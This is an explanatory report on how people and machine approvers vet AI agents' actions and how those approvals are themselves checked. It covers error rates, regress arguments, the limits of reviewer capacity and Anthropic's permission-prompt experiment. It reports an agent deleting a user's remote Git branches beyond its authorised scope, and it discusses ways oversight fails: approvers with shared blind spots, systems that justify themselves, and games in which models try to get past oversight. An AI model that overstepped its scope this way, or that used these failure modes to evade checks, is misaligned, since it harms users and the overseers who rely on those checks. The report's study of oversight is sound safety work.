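# Who checks the approval of AI agents' actions when people cannot keep up

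## What it means to approve an agent's action and to check the approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so most agent software can hold an action until the user or, increasingly, another program approves it. Approvers make mistakes, so organisations that rely on agents also need a way to check the approvals. People use "oversight" for both approving actions and checking approvals, as well as for several other activities, so the word can be ambiguous.

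Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, use the word "agent" only for software that plans and acts on its own, with tools, toward a user's goal. This excludes a program that just completes the line of code a developer is typing. An agent usually relies on a large language model, which only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out the actions. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command to delete a file, the program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request.

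The approval decision comes after an agent requests an action and before the tool runs. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls each request that goes to the approver an action, and the things it affects (a job, a service, a file) its targets. The tool runs only if the approver allows the action. If the approver blocks it, the agent receives a notice and may then try another approach or return to the user.

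Many requests never reach an approver. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user's standing rules settle some requests immediately, and the agent may read files and edit most of those in its working folder without asking. Nearly everything else goes to the approver, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. The approver used to be the user, who clicked "yes" or "no". In August 2026, a machine approver took over that job by default on several subscription plans, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

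### The deleted branches

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Developers keep branches on their own machines and copies on a shared server, called the remote, where colleagues can fetch them. The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic thinks an approver should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

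The agent in this case exceeded its authorization scope, the set of actions and targets that the user has permitted, though no malice was involved. Yang and colleagues count an action as authorized only if every target it names is in the permitted set, so one colleague's branch in a batch of twenty puts the whole command out of scope.

But users seldom spell out the set. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) require a grader to go through the changes an agent made during a run and state which of the user's instructions covers each one, or that none does. A question from the user does not count as permission, however enthusiastic it sounds. There was an instruction about the branches, and a grader would have to decide how much it covers.

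### Misses and false blocks

An approver can allow an action that should be blocked, which is a miss, or block an acceptable action, which is a false block. The miss rate is the share of actions that should be blocked that the approver allows. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. The different denominators matter. If one action in a thousand is bad, an approver that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

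To see how the two rates trade off, suppose an approver ranks ten proposed actions from least to most suspicious and blocks every action at or above a certain rank.

| Rank | Proposed action | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the project's tests | Allow |
| 2 | Install a library that the project already lists | Allow |
| 3 | Upload finished work to the user's own branch | Allow |
| 4 | Cancel a job whose name resembles the one the user gave | Block |
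| 5 | Delete a local branch that the user named | Allow |
| 6 | Delete the remote copies of "old" branches | Block |
| 7 | Overwrite a branch's history, as the user asked | Allow |
| 8 | Retry a failed release with the safety check off | Block |
| 9 | Erase a test database that the user named | Allow |
| 10 | Post internal code on a public site | Block |

Four of the ten actions should be blocked. If the approver blocks only action 10, it misses three of those four (75%) and stops no acceptable actions. If it blocks everything from 8 upward, it misses two (50%) and wrongly stops one of the six acceptable actions (17%). Blocking from 6 upward also catches the branch deletion, which leaves one miss (25%), but wrongly stops two acceptable actions (33%). To catch the mistaken job cancellation as well, the approver has to block from 4 upward, which wrongly stops three acceptable actions (50%).

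The rates trade off because good and bad actions lie mixed together in the ranking. Anthropic's measurements of its own machine approver have the same shape. The program works in two stages: a quick filter with instructions to err toward blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. With the slower stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so each one moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.)

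Clearer rules are one way to improve the ranking and so lower both error rates at once. Yang and colleagues had nine language models, in ten settings, judge the same recorded actions. Changing the model mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Even the setting that best separated good actions from bad missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating which targets the user permitted, the miss rate across all ten settings fell from 58% to 9%, and the false-block rate from 25% to 9%.

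False blocks also tend to be easier to detect than misses. When an approver wrongly blocks an action, the agent stalls or takes a detour, which gives a user who wanted the action a reason to notice. After a miss, the action runs and the task continues, so somebody has to look for the error to find it.

### Approval, monitoring, audit and accountability

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "human oversight" for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. "Human in the loop" is almost as broad. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the human may approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident. These tasks happen at different times and can prevent different problems.

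**Approval** comes before an action, which can't go ahead without it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate, because nothing happens unless the person acts. **Monitoring** takes place while the agent works, and the paper compares it to a switch, because the agent carries on until the person intervenes. The two can look similar, as they do at two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto it. If the human isn't paying attention, the approval rule holds up every action, while the veto rule lets them all through.

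Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgment, is not overseeing anything. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests, makes people more likely to approve this way. The request also has to arrive in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification, not control, when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

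An **audit** examines past actions and approval decisions after the actions have taken effect. It cannot prevent a mistaken deletion, for example, but it may lead to a repair, and it can change how the agent or the approver behaves next time. A review that happens before the actions take effect is still approval, however slow, as when an organisation holds a batch of actions overnight and releases them after a morning review. An audit also needs an auditor who can recognise the error. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes a reviewer who slips from one who lacks the understanding to find that kind of failure. Further review helps with slips but not with a lack of understanding.

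Manheim and Homewood define their terms differently from this report. They call what happens before or during an action "control" and keep "oversight" for governance and for what happens afterwards, so they would count an approval prompt as control rather than oversight.

**Accountability** means answering for the result by explaining it, repairing it and bearing the consequences. Manheim and Homewood treat it as a separate requirement that oversight can support but does not guarantee. One condition for accountability is that the system's behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this tracing. A manager can be accountable for the lost branches without having seen the command. Reconstructing the episode does not by itself make an auditor accountable for it.

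In practice people mix these jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them from one large technology company, and found that they set limits before a run, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Some mixture is probably unavoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends reserving human decisions for set points that depend on how risky and reversible an action is.

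### Judging the action and judging the approval

First-order oversight means judging whether an action is acceptable, while second-order oversight means judging whether an approval was sound and how often such approvals are sound. A meta-review is a review that covers the approval decision, not just the action.

A sound approval is different from a good outcome. Suppose the user did want the remote branches deleted. An approver who passed the command without reading it has not committed a miss, but the approval was worthless because the same habit would have let a catastrophic command through. A careful approver given misleading information can still make the wrong decision. One case rarely distinguishes a careful approver from a careless one, which is why the second-order question includes "how often".

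Approval rates do not show whether people review actions carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company concedes that most of these prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure could come from diligent reviewers who found little to object to or from people who clicked by reflex. Distinguishing the two requires testing reviewers on actions already known to be right or wrong to approve.

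Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation, as when a designer retrains a model whose performance is drifting. The researchers also describe a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts, and note that one person can work in several layers. Approving or blocking the branch deletion is real-time oversight, while counting how often an approver passes deletions of other people's branches is systemic oversight.

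Oversight is second-order when it checks the human oversight of an AI system, whether it is systemic or covers a single case. A supervisor who rereads one approval is therefore doing second-order oversight, while a designer who tracks a diagnostic model's errors across many cases is still doing first-order oversight. Baum and Laux allow for second-order oversight when they list the person in the process and that person's tools, along with the AI system and its output, as possible targets of a corrective intervention.

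Anthropic has published one second-order comparison of this sort. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with machine approval. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own approval mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Somebody would also have to check the model's grades, which raises the worry about an infinite regress.

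### Who could find out

If an approver lets the branch deletion through, a person watching the screen has almost no chance of stopping it, because a single command can remove every matching branch, probably before anyone has finished reading the command.

The user could find out minutes later from the agent's closing report, and is the one person who can say what "old branches" was supposed to mean. But the report is the agent's own account. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, advises readers to trust observed evidence over an agent's closing statement, and the user can easily do that here by listing the branches on the server to see which are missing. If the user doesn't notice the loss, a colleague may discover it weeks later when trying to fetch a branch that no longer exists. The colleague may still have a copy to restore it from, but won't learn who approved the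 deletion or why.

Checking an approval requires records. Claude Code can export its permission decisions as logged events, according to Soldani, and each event carries the identifier of the prompt the agent was working on. If the organisation had switched the export on beforehand, an auditor could match the request with the delete command and the approval. The auditor would still have to ask the user what the request meant and find out what information the approver had. In Anthropic's original design, the machine approver receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Such an approver would have had the words "clean up old branches" and a delete command aimed at the remote, but not the server's list of branches. Even on that information, the approval looks unsound, because the request did not mention the remote.

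Someone who reviewed many such approvals could also change the rule. The default rules that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog already block the deletion of remote branches as a destructive Git action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and "clean up old branches" does neither. These rules don't settle who is responsible for the lost work. The user wrote the vague request, Anthropic built the approver, and an employer may have chosen to rely on it.

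## Whether every overseer needs another overseer

If a model grades the decisions of a machine approver, somebody may want to check the grades, and somebody else may want to check that person's work. The regress argument turns this worry into a case against relying on any approval at all:

1. Every approver can make mistakes.
2. Anything that can make mistakes must be checked before people rely on it.
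3. Only another overseer can check an overseer.
4. There are only finitely many overseers.

So every chain of overseers ends with one that nobody has checked. Nobody can rely on that overseer, so nobody can rely on the one it checked, and so on down to the original approval.

Hurwicz (2007) took the question in the title of his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from the Roman poet Juvenal. Juvenal thought that a husband gains nothing by setting guards over his wife, because he can't trust the guards either. Some five centuries earlier, Plato had taken the opposite view in the *Republic*. Socrates says that the guardians who rule the city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks the daily newspapers show that Glaucon was wrong, because officials plainly need oversight and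 get a good deal of it. But Juvenal's question suggests an endless series of guardians, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." Fewer are needed if one guardian watches several others, but the guardians may then run out of capacity.

An endless series is not always a fault in a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, each of which has a successor, and few people find that troubling. It is more troubling if every event needs an earlier event as its cause, because there is good evidence that past time is finite. The number of overseers is finite too. But the regress of events also depends on "earlier than" never looping back on itself, and "checks" can loop, as when two colleagues check each other's work. Every member of a finite group can therefore have a checker, and all four premises can be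 true without a final overseer.

Philosophers who study justified belief face the same choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, a chain of reasons can stop, repeat or go on forever. A chain of overseers can't go on forever, so it has to end with an overseer that nobody checks or loop back to an earlier one.

### Mistakes, and what it takes to check for them

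Much evidence shows that approvers make mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people review records of agents' work and found that the reviewers missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. So putting a person at the end of the chain does not guarantee that approvals are correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as one more stage whose reliability somebody has to establish, and warns that a handoff to a person can make an unvalidated result look verified.

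The claim that an approver "must be checked" is ambiguous. If every decision needs another decision to check it, the checking never ends. If people only need to know how often the approver goes wrong, a limited number of checks may be enough, just as a laboratory that has tested a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water doesn't retest it at every reading.

An approver's mistakes can be found without another approver. If an approver lets an agent delete "old branches" from a server, for example, a list of the remaining branches shows which ones are gone. The checker can also be much less capable than whatever it checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person questions a more capable model and trusts its answer only if it passes checks, each of which has a limited chance of accepting a false claim. If that chance is at most one half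 and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them less than once in a thousand times. Questioning the model without such checks works less well. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, many human judges went wrong because the model had obscured the relevant evidence. Some questions can't be checked this way, because only the user knows the answer, such as what "old branches" meant.

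Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives the regress argument some support. An evaluator can't grade a distinction it can't perceive, and finding the limits of its perception takes a sharper evaluator, which has limits of its own. Mahran concludes that this regress has no privileged end point. But he also proves that an extra monitor adds something exactly when it can tell apart two cases that the existing monitors confuse. For example, if one judge of mathematical solutions reads only the final answers and another reads only the reasoning, each catches faults the other can't see, and neither has to be the better judge. Similarly, a short script that lists the server's branches is far less capable than a machine approver, but it has information that the approver in the deletion case lacked.

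### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz thought Juvenal too pessimistic and described several arrangements that work without an endless series of guards. The guards he considers fail through dishonesty, because they gain from breaking the rules, and he counts enforcement as successful when it makes breaking the rules less attractive than following them. A machine approver that allows a bad deletion has more likely misread the situation, and better incentives can't fix that. Some of his remedies therefore apply to machine approvers better than others.

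Some rules need no guard because a physical device enforces them. Hurwicz mentions car parks where a device slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit, and offenders left on an island too far from shore to swim back. He considers this perhaps the least important way to avoid needing another overseer, but it applies best to software. If the agent's account on the server has no right to delete branches, the deletion fails even if the approver allows it. This works only if someone set the limit correctly and the agent cannot change it. The rule must also be crude enough for a device to apply, so it can block legitimate actions. The car park device would slash an ambulance's tyres too, and an account without deletion rights also stops deletions that the user wants.

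*FormalJudge* (2026) attempts something similar for subtler rules. A language model extracts individual facts from the record of an agent's work. A solver, which is a program that derives conclusions mechanically, then combines those facts into a verdict. Persuasion doesn't affect the solver, but a wrong fact from the language model can still lead to a wrong verdict.

Hurwicz's second group is **officials who sincerely back the rules** and have the power or standing to keep lower guardians in line. He calls them "intervenors", gives honest judges as an example and admits that they may be rare. Glaucon had in effect assumed that all guardians were like this. The remedy depends on finding such people and putting them in charge. The software counterpart would be a model trained to respect the user's limits. People can judge an official by years of public conduct, but must judge a new model mostly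 by test results. Even a sincere approver can allow the wrong command if it lacks the right information.

Voters can help even where no official is honest. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters can remove the supervisors, which gives them a selfish reason to keep the police in order. Oversight then runs in a circle, because the police also guard the voters. Self-interest can also work without elections. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their superiors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

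Both arrangements assume that somebody discovers the wrongdoing and that the wrongdoers fear the consequences. The threat of losing office has no effect on a program, but the company that sells it can still be deterred by the prospect of losing customers, provided that those customers learn what the program missed. One way to find the misses is to plant test cases in an approver's work.

Finally, Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle. The first guards a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He says this works if being watched makes each guard truthful. That is a large assumption, since three guards who agree to split the treasure can all vouch for one another. It is easy to connect three machine approvers this way, but if they share the same blind spots, they may all approve the same bad command. In the worst case,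 a system checks itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify it.

### A theorem about towers of AI supervisors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) presents a mathematical version of the regress argument. It considers a tower of AI systems in which each supervisor certifies that the system below it is safe. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction. A weaker supervisor would see only part of an AGI's behaviour and could miss violations elsewhere, so the paper concludes that an adequate supervisor must also be an AGI.

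According to the theorem, no finite tower of such supervisors can give an algorithmic guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe as it changes. The top supervisor has no certificate of its own, and if another is added above it, the new one lacks a certificate instead.

The proof builds on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as never printing a password. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it. In this part of the proof, Gumbau Mezquita correctly applies the theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status through the next self-modification. Under certain conditions, chiefly that self-modification turns at least one safe program unsafe, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its status will survive.

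Although no procedure works for every program, an algorithm might still certify the particular supervisor in the tower, so the proof's conclusion that none can doesn't follow. Suppose, for example, that programs take in a whole number and return a whole number, that a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 13, and that each self-modification adds 1 to all of a program's answers. A program that always answers 12 is safe now but unsafe after one modification. The theorem on self-modification applies here, so no procedure works for every program. Yet a program that always answers 20 will answer 21 after one modification, then 22, and never 13, so it is certain to stay safe.

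(There is also a smaller gap. The proof uses the safety property of the supervised system where it needs a different property, that of supervising correctly. An extra assumption could probably repair this.)

The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a real supervisor, though perhaps nobody will ever prove this about something so much more complicated than the toy program. The theorem applies only to supervisors that modify themselves, so it doesn't cover a machine approver whose model and instructions stay fixed between updates.

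Gumbau Mezquita concedes several of these points. An exhaustive search can in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe. If a system can modify itself only through a small set of permitted changes, the theorem may no longer apply to it. No general theorem can establish whether a particular deployed system ever fails, because that is an empirical question.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that exhaustive search leads to a regress of its own, because checking one computer completely takes a much larger computer, which would take an even larger one to check. They also start from Rice's theorem, but they recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to certify arbitrary systems. In one design, a judging program examines every output of a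 model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish running, the system can't release an output that the judge rejects, however the model behaves. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge. Even with a proof that the system follows the judge's rule, people still have to decide whether the rule is right.

### Certainty and error rates

Even a sound version of the tower theorem would only rule out certainty about everything a system will ever do, and people rely on dangerous technology without that certainty. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States requires the frequency of core damage in nuclear reactors to stay below one in 10,000 per year. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares an acceptable failure rate for AI to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some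 accidents will still happen. Choosing the acceptable failure rate is a decision about values, and measurement can then show whether a system meets it.

An approver with a miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent test cases without a miss. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, after *n* clean tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harm at this standard takes 299 clean tests. Anthropic's test set had 52 dangerous actions, so even if its approver had caught all of them, the true miss rate could have been nearly 6%.

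This method is impractical for very rare failures. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and showing a one-in-a-billion failure rate by sampling alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests combining proof with sampling, by proving that the program behaves correctly in most cases and sampling only the rest. If the remaining cases come up less than once in a billion runs, they don't need to be sampled.

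A measured rate also holds only for the kind of cases in the test. Kaur requires that the test cases resemble real use and that the system hasn't merely learned to pass the test. An attacker makes these conditions harder to meet, because they can repeatedly send a kind of command that they have found gets past the approver. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that safety research must bound the worst outcomes, and that good average performance isn't enough.

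Adding overseers can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how they are connected. Engels and colleagues studied towers in which a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Ten steps with a 95% chance each give a 60% chance overall. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. From the results, they estimated that a tower facing a considerably stronger opponent would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The models they used are now well out of date, but the chances still multiply with each step.

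A second reviewer can catch bad actions that the first misses. If both must approve an action, and each independently misses 17% of bad actions, about 3% (17% of 17%) get past both. Real reviewers tend to share some errors, so the gain is usually smaller. Each extra reviewer can also block acceptable actions.

### Where checking can stop

A chain of checkers can reasonably end at a point that people trust for stated reasons, such as a measured error rate or a device simple enough to inspect. Stating the reasons lets others dispute them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system of this kind for comparing answers from chatbots. A cheap model judges a case only if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a stronger one. The user chooses how often the verdicts should agree with people's, and the method guarantees that rate. In one test, the system agreed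 with people over 80% of the time while deciding almost 80% of the cases. The chain ends in human judgment, so anyone who thinks people judge these cases badly can dispute it on that ground.

Mutual checking can work if the checkers have different information and at least one of them can compare the reports with the facts, for example by counting the treasure in Hurwicz's circle. The higher checks can also be easier than the lower ones. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) describes institutions as layers of accountability, each supporting the next. In a passage that the weblog (Roughly) Daily reproduces, Lie-Panis explains that institutions turn the hard problem of coordinating dozens of people into the easier one of trusting a few visible people, whom others can praise or blame.

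People can also stop adding checks when **the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents**. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the point of using agents. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad, the approver misses 17% of the bad ones, and each miss does $500 of damage on average. Misses then cost an average of 8.5 cents per action. A second check that catches 80% of them saves 6.8 cents per action, and a third that catches 80% of the rest saves 1.4 cents. If each check costs 2 cents per action, only the second is worth paying for.

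At $50,000 per miss, the same calculation justifies five checks in all. It probably overestimates the later checks, because the misses that get past several checks are likely to be the hardest to catch. The calculation also needs a figure for the damage, which nobody can sensibly give for some irreversible harms. In those cases, it may be better to prevent the agent from taking the action than to add another reviewer.

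## How much a human reviewer can check

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each agent takes 120 actions an hour, and a person has to approve every action. That makes 6,000 decisions an hour. At 30 seconds each, they take 50 hours of work for every hour the agents run, so the organisation needs 50 reviewers working without breaks. Needing one reviewer per agent removes much of the reason for having agents.

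The usual solution is to let software decide most requests and escalate the rest to a person. If the software escalates 1% of 6,000 actions an hour, people face 60 decisions an hour, which one reviewer can handle in half an hour. The number of reviewers needed is the number of actions per hour, times the share escalated, times the hours each decision takes. For 6,000 actions an hour, the results are as follows.

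| Time per decision | Reviewers if people see every action | Reviewers if people see 10% | Reviewers if people see 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A reviewer can read a command in thirty seconds but often needs longer to judge it. Deciding whether an agent may delete some "old branches" requires the user's request, the list of branches and some idea of who owns them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver also has to keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done, and someone who handles several agents has to work this out again at every switch. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it slow to read code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to review everything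 again because it might have changed something elsewhere.

The table also assumes that requests arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes a single reviewer *s* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before review as *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 60 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, *ρ* is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. With 114 requests an hour, slightly less than twice as many, *ρ* is 0.95 and the average wait is almost five minutes. Real requests can bunch up more than random ones do. If a server goes down and all 50 agents ask at once for permission to work around it, the reviewer is under pressure to hurry because the last agent has to wait about 25 minutes.

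Harm may also come from a combination of actions. An agent might copy a customer table into a temporary folder, tidy the folder, and an hour later upload its contents to a public site as part of a release. Each step looks ordinary, and a reviewer who sees only the upload has no reason to suspect that it contains customer data. Multiplying the number of actions by the seconds spent reviewing each one assumes that each can be judged separately.

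Escalation also leaves most decisions to the software. If one action in a thousand is bad, which makes six bad actions an hour, and the software misses 17% of them, as Anthropic's approver did in its early tests, then about one bad action an hour runs without a person seeing it, no matter how good the reviewer is.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. Something similar is already happening to the volunteers who maintain open-source software, the free code that much other software relies on. They have to read every change or bug report that a stranger submits, and agents can now write submissions far faster than volunteers can read them. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source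 software* (2026), these submissions have so far hit the most popular projects, which have the most people to deal with them, and maintainers of smaller projects fear they will be next. Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, stopped accepting submissions from AI agents. This brings the work back to a level that volunteers can handle, but an organisation can hardly ban the agents it runs itself.

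### What repetition does to attention

Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it well. The most familiar reason is approval fatigue, which builds up over a session and should ease with rest.

Rest does less to reduce **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Permission prompts make this bias more likely because the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before forming their own view. The bias is probably strongest where the reviewer knows least. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit."

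A third difficulty arises when almost everything a reviewer sees is fine. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the **low-prevalence effect**. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, and training doesn't remove it. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had newly trained airport screeners look through five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

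This is partly because people change what they count as suspicious. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. They find fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms, much like an approver who raises the cutoff to block only the most glaring actions. They also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image. Changing the cutoff can't make up for that, because they can't recognise a weapon they haven't looked at.

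Approving commands differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But bad actions are probably very rare for most approvers. If one action in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who handles 120 an hour sees one about every eight hours. The proportion is similar in breast screening, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of cancer in Australia at 115 per 100,000. Escalation makes bad actions more common among the requests a reviewer sees, a benefit that the capacity arithmetic leaves out. If the software catches five of the six bad actions in an hour and puts them among 60 requests, one request in twelve is bad, and the reviewer has more reason to look. Even so, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% of targets or more when one item in ten or fewer contains a target.

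The same paper describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people detect more rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. The result supports planting test cases in a reviewer's queue. It also suggests that slowing people down may do little unless they learn what they have missed.

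Over months and years, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983, Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to handle the unusual, difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer." Their evidence for the long-term loss comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot, so we can only guess how fast people who approve agents' actions lose their skill.

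### One dangerous prompt among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

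The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's machine approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the machine approver blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester blocked one that the machine approver allowed. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine approver's rate stayed flat.

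With this many testers, chance could shift the human rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the gap is real for these people and these commands. It's less clear how far it applies elsewhere. The testers had nothing at stake, and a developer whose own database was about to be deleted would probably check more carefully. A developer would also know the project and recognise a wrong target that an outsider would miss. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers still approved most of the dangerous commands.

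Anthropic was also testing its own product. It decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The same announcement says that teams using the machine approver complete about 25% more code changes. A program's makers have probably prepared it for the commands they consider dangerous. Programs have more trouble with commands that look ordinary but exceed what a particular user permitted. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, language models missed 58% of such actions until somebody spelled out the permitted targets. The gap between people and software might be much smaller for these commands.

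The experiment also measured only misses, so judging the 89% also requires a false-block rate, meaning how often harmless actions are blocked. Anthropic's earlier measurements on ordinary work provide that rate for the program, but the experiment did not measure it for people.

Approval fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but there are at least two other possible causes. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned that danger is rare and may miss it even when alert, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Testers who barely read may also get through more prompts than careful ones, which would give them a larger share of the late group even if nobody's attention declined. A break would help with tiredness, but it wouldn't change what the reviewer expects to see.

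The 13.6% figure probably wouldn't hold for developers working on their own projects. But the experiment is good evidence that a prompt people see dozens of times a day is a weak safeguard when they have little reason to expect trouble.

Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people push back when a question seems worth their time. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before a piece of work. The difference doesn't reflect attention alone, because a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and they may reject a plan just because they have thought of a better one. Reviewing a plan also takes less effort than reviewing the dozens of commands that follow from it, but the agent may not keep to the plan.

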